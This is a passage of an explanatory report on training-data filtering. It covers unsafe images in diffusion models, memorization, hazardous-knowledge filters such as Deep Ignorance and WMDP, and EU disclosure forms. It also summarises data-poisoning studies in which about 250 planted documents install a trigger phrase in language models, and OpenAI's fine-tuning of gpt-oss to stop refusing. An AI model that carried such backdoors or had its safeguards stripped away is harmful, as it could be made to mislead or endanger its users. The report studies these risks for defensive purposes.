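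The researchers also tried to separate the share of unsafe images from total exposure to them, by training a model on 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. By the end, it had seen unsafe images about as many times as the 1.2% model had. On a smaller set of 4,000 prompts, its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while the 1.2% model had reached 20.0%. This suggests that share matters more than exposure, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one run, and each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the final gap of 1.2 points could be chance. Unsafe rates also fell during training in all the models, which could have hidden an effect of extra exposure.

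For a fixed amount of training, lowering the share of unsafe material in the data makes this kind of model safer under adversarial prompts. It is still unclear whether showing the model unsafe material the same number of times would do less harm if spread over a longer training run.

### Why the rate never reached zero

The model trained on no images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of prompts. One possible cause is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. To test this, the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers labelled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the pool, and trained a new model. It still produced unsafe images for 13.6% of prompts.

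They also say that the original "0%" pool contained far too few missed unsafe images to explain the floor, since a majority of the other classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the pool. Their own results weaken this argument. In their experiment, 1.2% unsafe images added 4 points, and on the curve they fitted to their results, a missed 1% would add nearly 5. Missed images could therefore explain part of the 16.6% floor, which is consistent with its drop to 13.6% under the stricter filter. Most of the floor remained under that filter, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

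Another possible cause was that the training pictures were synthetic. The researchers trained a model on about 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed, and the rate rose to 23.1%. This figure should be compared with 16.6%, not 13.6%, because only one classifier had filtered the real images. The researchers did not train a model on real images that all four classifiers had passed.

The researchers attribute this to the model combining safe parts into unsafe images. A model that has learned from harmless pictures what a knife, blood and a frightened face look like can put them together on request. They also ran 256 of the test prompts 16 times each on a 0% model. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% did on some attempts and 2% did every time. The floor is therefore mostly due to chance on each attempt rather than to a fixed set of prompts that always produce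 unsafe images.

They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, and other causes probably contribute. The model's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, was trained on separate data that the image filter did not cover. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe content lowered the minimum rate of unsafe outputs to 9.6%. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged some outputs, given how much the four disagreed about the overall rate.

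Because models can combine concepts, Creţu and colleagues tested filtering out all pictures of children, not only CSAM. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of these pictures. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce images of a child wearing glasses, the study's harmless stand-in for CSAM, though it took more attempts.

Further training on safe images can also make a model produce more unsafe ones, even if its original dataset was clean. The *No Safe Dose* researchers trained each model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The unsafe rate of the 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and its advantage over the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers think the extra training made the models better at drawing in general, including unsafe things.

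### Why 250 planted documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about proportion. The paper is about poisoning, or deliberately planting material in training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase, called a trigger, appeared in its input.

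In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of attack documents rather than their share of the training text. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

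The two studies varied different things, however. Souly and colleagues trained their models on each planted document once, so adding clean text lowered the planted documents' share of the data without changing the models' exposure to them. In *No Safe Dose*, exposure rose with the share. The two results would agree if the effect depended on exposure in both studies.

Evidence from ordinary text suggests that memorization depends on more than the number of exposures. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training text, with 1 to 256 copies of each. They used the same insertions in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion, so the number of exposures was equal. On nearly all tasks, their 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when trained on the larger corpus. Smaller models that met the insertions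 only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found an even sharper effect of proportion when they mixed invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a very small model (70 million parameters) learned almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. It began to learn them once their share passed about 30%. The researchers think this happens because a model has limited capacity and uses it where it most reduces prediction errors overall.

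Those thresholds do not apply directly to a large model, because the critical share falls as models grow. Wei and colleagues likewise found that their larger model memorized text after fewer copies. Dilution therefore protects large models less than small ones.

The general damage from bad data also depends on how much of the training data is bad. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction of the training text at random and found that the model's performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of that fraction.

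Planted triggers probably behave differently because no other text conflicts with them, however much clean text is added. If a phrase appears only in the planted documents, the model learns what follows it from those documents alone, and they all show the same thing. An ordinary leftover, such as a racist rant that a word list missed, shares its words and subjects with a vast number of other pages, most of which train the model toward different text.

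Adding clean data can even make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user named Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The model apparently learned from the contrast that the name mattered. When the name was left out of the original 5,000 examples, the effect disappeared. The result supports the idea that a trigger needs something to set it apart, though pretraining may work differently from fine-tuning.

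The figure of 250 therefore has little bearing on ordinary harmful pages. DFRLab cites it as a reason to worry about Russian propaganda in Common Crawl, writing that so few documents can compromise a model's answers. But propaganda articles use the same words as other news coverage and compete with it. Many similar articles could still influence a model, especially on subjects that few other sites cover, though the poisoning study did not test that.

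The result has limits even for deliberate attacks. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours. In a related experiment with a different trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would still work after the safety training that models normally receive before release.

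### What about 2,000 links could do to a model

The 2,236 links that LAION matched to hash lists make up about 0.00004% of LAION-5B. The lowest non-zero share tested in *No Safe Dose* was 0.6%, about 16,000 times as high. Extending the study's fitted curve to LAION's share gives an increase in unsafe outputs of less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody has tested the curve near such a low share, and the study included no illegal material, but a measurable effect on the model's overall behaviour is very unlikely.

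The legal sexual images that LAION's classifier marked as unsafe make up about 3% of the dataset, which is within the range the study tested. There are about 78,000 of them for every matched link. If a model trained on all of LAION-5B could produce sexual images, it learned to do so almost entirely from these. Deleting the 2,236 links would have made little difference to that ability, or to the model's ability to combine it with pictures of children, which fits Thiel's caution on this point.

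The poisoning study did not cover image generators, and its examples were designed to teach a model one response to one phrase. The abuse images came from many websites, with whatever captions those sites used. The study therefore doesn't show that 2,236 links are enough to affect a trained model, even though 2,236 is more than the 250 examples it used.

A serious harm to one person may not show up in an average over thousands of outputs. A model might learn a particular victim's likeness from many different pictures, or reproduce a single picture that appears many times in its training data.

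*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough estimate of how many training pictures a model needs to imitate a person's likeness. The researchers counted the pictures of various celebrities, politicians and art styles in the LAION data, then had Stable Diffusion models generate images of each. Recognizable imitation began at about 200 to 600 training pictures, depending on the subject and the model. For one victim to reach 200, nearly 9% of the 2,236 links would have to show that person. This seems unlikely for most victims, but it cannot be ruled out because nobody has published a breakdown by victim.

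The threshold is only approximate. Verma and colleagues compared different people within existing models, instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person. They also assumed that each picture contributes equally, and they studied people whose names appear in captions. Still, the number of pictures of a person is more informative here than their share of the dataset, because a model may learn the face of someone with 500 pictures in LAION-5B even though those pictures are a negligible part of it.

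### Why repeated copies matter

Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimated in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* that about 700 million images, roughly a third of the English part of LAION-5B, were duplicates. They used these duplicates to find more images that Stable Diffusion could copy exactly.

Exact copying is rare. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had recovered only about 100 training images from Stable Diffusion after trying 350,000 prompts. The images that models copy tend to be heavily duplicated, but duplication alone does not predict copying well. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) examined about 50 groups of near-identical images with at least 250 copies each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely reproduced some of them, but only those whose copies also had similar captions.

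The abuse images that Stanford's neighbour search matched in one segment of LAION-5B had at most eight copies each, far below 250, so a model would probably not reproduce most of them exactly. But other segments may contain more copies, and researchers have not established a safe number. For text, Wei and colleagues detected signs of memorization in some passages after four copies, although their models did not start to reproduce those passages until about 16.

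Removing duplicates before training seems to reduce exact copying of training images. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2, using perceptual hashes. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that Webster's lists of copied images include 86 exact copies for version 1 and 4 for version 2.1. Partial copies, where the model repeats a layout but changes some details, hardly fell, from 219 to 215. The lists are not exhaustive, and the two versions also differed in other ways, including a stricter filter for sexual images in version 2.

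De-duplication can delete extra copies of an image without anyone knowing what it shows. Unlike hash lists, it therefore works on abuse images that no child-protection body has catalogued, reducing how often they are repeated. But it leaves one copy of each, so a de-duplicated dataset can still be illegal to possess.

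## What the audits imply for claims of hazardous-knowledge filtering

Several AI developers say they remove text about weapons from their training data. An inability argument based on this filtering combines two claims, that the filter removed the dangerous text and that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The audits of LAION-5B and C4 give good reason to doubt that any filter removes everything. They are much weaker evidence about capability, because a model may learn little from a few leftover documents and may also work out dangerous information from harmless ones.

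### What developers have disclosed

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said its classifiers had filtered the training data for material including CSAM, hateful content, violence and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) information. It warned that filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to their model card, OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters on their data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

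OpenAI's descriptions of its main models have been vaguer. For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its classifiers "help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content", giving sexual content involving a minor as an example. For GPT-5.6, it changed "prevent" to "prevent or reduce", which fits the audits better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering in its section on training data, and the only purpose mentioned is reducing personal information. OpenAI may still filter for weapons knowledge, but nobody can tell from that section.

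Anthropic's descriptions are just as general. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and it uses similar wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic added safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity to Fable 5, the version for general use, so it evidently does not rely on the model lacking hazardous knowledge.

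In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements about harmful-content filtering from several developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the developers gave precise details of what or how much they had filtered, how they had done it, or how well it had worked. LAION and the makers of C4 published far more about their filters, but outsiders still could not calculate the filters' recall.

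### Two companies' experiments

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested both on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code.

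The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That remaining advantage may come from dangerous text the filter missed, ordinary science, or tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, according to O'Brien and colleagues, so scores near 30% are hard to interpret.

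Chen and colleagues had no labelled web pages on which to test their classifiers, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless documents. On these, the classifier they chose had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 out of 1. A detector that needed more compute scored 0.96. But when the researchers added that detector to the filter as a second step, the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly above that of the unfiltered model. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

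They also read samples of what the filter flagged and found these matched the content they wanted to remove. Like LAION's inspection of its deleted images, this checks precision but not recall. The post does not give the share of the data the filter removed.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares two models OpenAI released, gpt-oss and o4-mini, which have similar general abilities. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut.

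This result is unsurprising, because half of a dataset still leaves a model much to learn from. It also does not test the CBRN filters, because Wallace and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI had used them for o4-mini. To measure the filters' effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them.

### Deep Ignorance, the best-documented case

O'Brien and colleagues made that comparison and published their code and models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 410 million web documents, followed by a shorter final stage of 89 million documents that included more science.

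The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive areas of biology. The strictest version removes every document containing at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final training stage, close to the 7.6% of pages that C4's word list removed. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared about half, so the filter removed 4.96% of that stage.

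The researchers used questions from WMDP to test biology knowledge in two ways. For the multiple-choice test, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. For the second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Filter on web documents | Filter on final stage | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General knowledge |
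|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When each answer appeared separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept half or more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps partly because some answers were still easy to guess. A developer could truthfully report either result, but they would give quite different impressions of the filter.

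The model was weak in biology even without filtering. It scored 53% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 61 to 72% for other open models of roughly similar size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a small, lightly trained model from learning this material, but it does not show whether filtering works as well on a much larger model.

### What the 98% recall figure covers

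O'Brien and colleagues report that their word list caught 98% of the target documents in a test set. But most of the test documents were either scientific papers from the collection that had supplied the list's terms or language-model rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles.

The researchers also added web pages to the test set, but only pages that the word list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Recall was 98.02% on 9,782 target documents without the web pages and 98.21% on 10,809 with them. Both published figures imply about 194 misses. The list's recall on ordinary web pages, which made up most of the training data, is unknown.

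The same data allow a rough estimate of how many target documents remained. A language model labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages, 11% of them as on target. If that share holds for all 34.5 million web documents that the list flagged, the list caught about 3.9 million target documents. It would have missed about 80,000 if its recall was 98%, or about 440,000 if its recall was 90%.

Many of these documents would contain nothing dangerous, since the label covers a broad area of biology. Still, tens of thousands of relevant documents probably remained in the training data, yet the models did no better than guessing on one of the two tests. If the estimate is roughly right, a filter can miss many relevant documents and still greatly reduce what a model learns.

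The estimate also implies that nearly nine in ten of the removed web documents were not hazardous, probably a higher rate of wrongful removal than C4's word list had. Removing them did little measurable harm to the models' general knowledge, though standard tests might not detect a loss in a related field such as vaccine research.

### What filtering did not prevent

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

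O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run more. They think finding good training text would be harder. Building the WMDP questions and their document collection cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could similarly use facts missing from its training data. A later safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the abstracts. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

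The researchers also tested a model that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Retraining it to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. This explanation fits the finding that models trained without any pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images, since the models could combine harmless parts.

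If they are right, hazardous-knowledge filtering is more likely to change a model than C4's word list was, because the word list targeted offensive language. But some dangerous tasks depend less on rare facts than on general skill in planning and troubleshooting, which a model can learn from harmless text.

### Whether filtering works on larger models

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested filtering on models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It calculated how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered models did.

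For the largest models, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient at teaching medicine, and removing individual medical tokens made it about 7,000 times less efficient. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The researchers warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Their largest model was too small to show whether this would happen.

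They also tested how much classification errors matter by randomly flipping some of the filter's decisions. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Even a slightly higher error rate made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the rate was high. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but this also made the models somewhat worse at other subjects.

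Random errors are probably less harmful than the errors of a real filter. If a filter misses one hazardous document in ten at random, it still removes most of the documents on every topic. If it misses the same number because it cannot recognise a particular subject or language, a model could learn that subject in full. Overall recall would be the same in both cases, so developers should also report recall by topic.

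### How far the comparison with LAION-5B and C4 goes

In some ways, dangerous text is harder to filter than the material in LAION-5B. There are no equivalent hash lists for dangerous documents, and such a list would help less because an author can state the same fact in many ways. Publishing one would also guide readers to the material. Out of caution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed, much as LAION had to avoid revealing which links it had deleted.

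People also disagree more about what counts as hazardous knowledge. A paper on how a virus spreads may help people develop vaccines as well as weapons. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark as their target instead of defining hazardous knowledge themselves, and they acknowledge that a developer could not do this for a real product. Chen and colleagues suspect that their more expensive detector did badly because a short written instruction cannot capture the definition of harm.

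General-purpose safety filters are no substitute for hazardous-knowledge filters, because most of them look for hateful or sexual text. Stranisci and colleagues used Llama Guard to check sentences that four such filters had passed. Of the sentences it flagged as unsafe, 6.7% were in the category "indiscriminate weapons", the third most common. Nobody checked how many of these were really dangerous, and the filters were not designed to catch them. A developer that reports only "safety filtering" may therefore not have looked for weapons knowledge.

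Outsiders also cannot search the training data of leading models, as they could with LAION-5B and C4.

The comparison is also unfair to hazardous-knowledge filtering, which can tolerate some misses. One document about a pathogen may have almost no effect on a model, but even one abuse image is too many, whatever a model learns from it. A developer filtering hazardous knowledge can also delete whole areas of science to be safe, whereas LAION's users wanted ordinary pictures of children and adults to stay.

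The audits undermine any claim that no dangerous text remains in a filtered dataset. They do not refute the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which could be true even if many dangerous documents remain. Checking that claim requires testing the model, because a model trained on a perfectly clean dataset might still work out the answer from general science or look it up.

### Testing the model directly

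Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with it. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then to perform as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser.

The results show why claims about filtering need to be tested. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts, so the filters had clearly not left it ignorant of the subject. It still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

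OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its earlier model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. A model at the High level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after retraining.

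That conclusion depends on the tests and on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as High, and hardly at all on the filters. It also depends on how hard the testers tried, because a better attack might have drawn more out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues say the same about their own attacks, which can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the results suggest.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's methods and reported that OpenAI had adopted eight of seventeen recommendations, including five of the six that METR had classed as highly urgent. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication and had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR says that its conclusions did not change. The review was far from fully independent, but no outside group has published a similar one of OpenAI's data filters.

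Developers have largely stopped arguing that their most capable models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities in biology. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High capability in biology since 2025, starting with ChatGPT Agent. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the same year, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. Both companies rely on refusals, monitoring and restricted access instead. These safeguards work only while the company controls the model, so arguments from inability matter most for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

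A capability test shows what a model can do after the attacks that the testers tried. If the developer also has good evidence that the hazardous knowledge was largely missing from the filtered training data, there is more reason to expect the model to withstand an attack that nobody tried.

### What would make a filtering claim checkable

A developer would first have to define what it meant to remove. "Harmful content" is too vague to measure. A list of topics, with examples of what the filter should remove and what it should keep, would be enough for the public, and the developer could share more sensitive examples with vetted reviewers.

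The developer would then need to estimate the residual from a random sample of what the filter kept. O'Brien and colleagues labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages. With the same effort, they could have labelled as many unflagged pages and expected about 16 misses if the filter's recall was 98%, or about 87 if it was 90%, a large enough difference to distinguish the two rates. If they had found none, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 15,000 missed documents among the 375 million remaining, provided that the labeller recognised every target.

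The labeller would also flag some harmless pages by mistake. If it did this for one harmless page in a thousand, there would be about 75 such pages, and experts could read them all in a few days.

The check should use a detector that is independent of the filter. In the Deep Ignorance study, the same language model compiled the word list and labelled the web pages, so any relevant material it missed could escape both. Chen and colleagues wrote their test documents with a model from the same family as some of their detectors. A second detector, built by other people from other examples, would be more likely to expose such gaps. Experts would still have to settle disagreements between the two.

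Outsiders also need some access, though not a copy of the training data. A biosecurity group could run its own detector on the developer's computers and publish only the counts. The developer could reasonably ask to check the report for dangerous details, but it should not be able to suppress an unfavourable count.

Finally, the developer should report how the filter affected the model. The clearest evidence comes from training two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, as O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. did. That would be very expensive for a leading model, but a developer could do it with smaller models and publish how the effect changes with size.

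### What the EU's disclosure form requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a completed form may contain little of the information described above.

The form gives data amounts only in broad ranges. OpenAI ticked the highest range for each type of data, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It named Common Crawl as a source of text and described its other public datasets in general terms.

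The form has space under "Removal of illegal content" for a general description of the measures taken. OpenAI wrote two sentences, stating that its measures "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". This does not show which measures OpenAI used on which data, whose hash lists it had, or how much it removed or missed. LAION's 2024 release notes provide most of these details for a single dataset.

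The form has no section for hazardous knowledge. Most text about dangerous biology is legal to possess, so it falls outside the section on illegal content. Developers can describe other aspects of their data processing in an optional box, where OpenAI entered "N/A". A developer can therefore complete the form without disclosing whether it filtered for weapons knowledge. A developer that did filter can use the box to publish its definition of that knowledge, the share of documents it removed and its estimate of how much remains.
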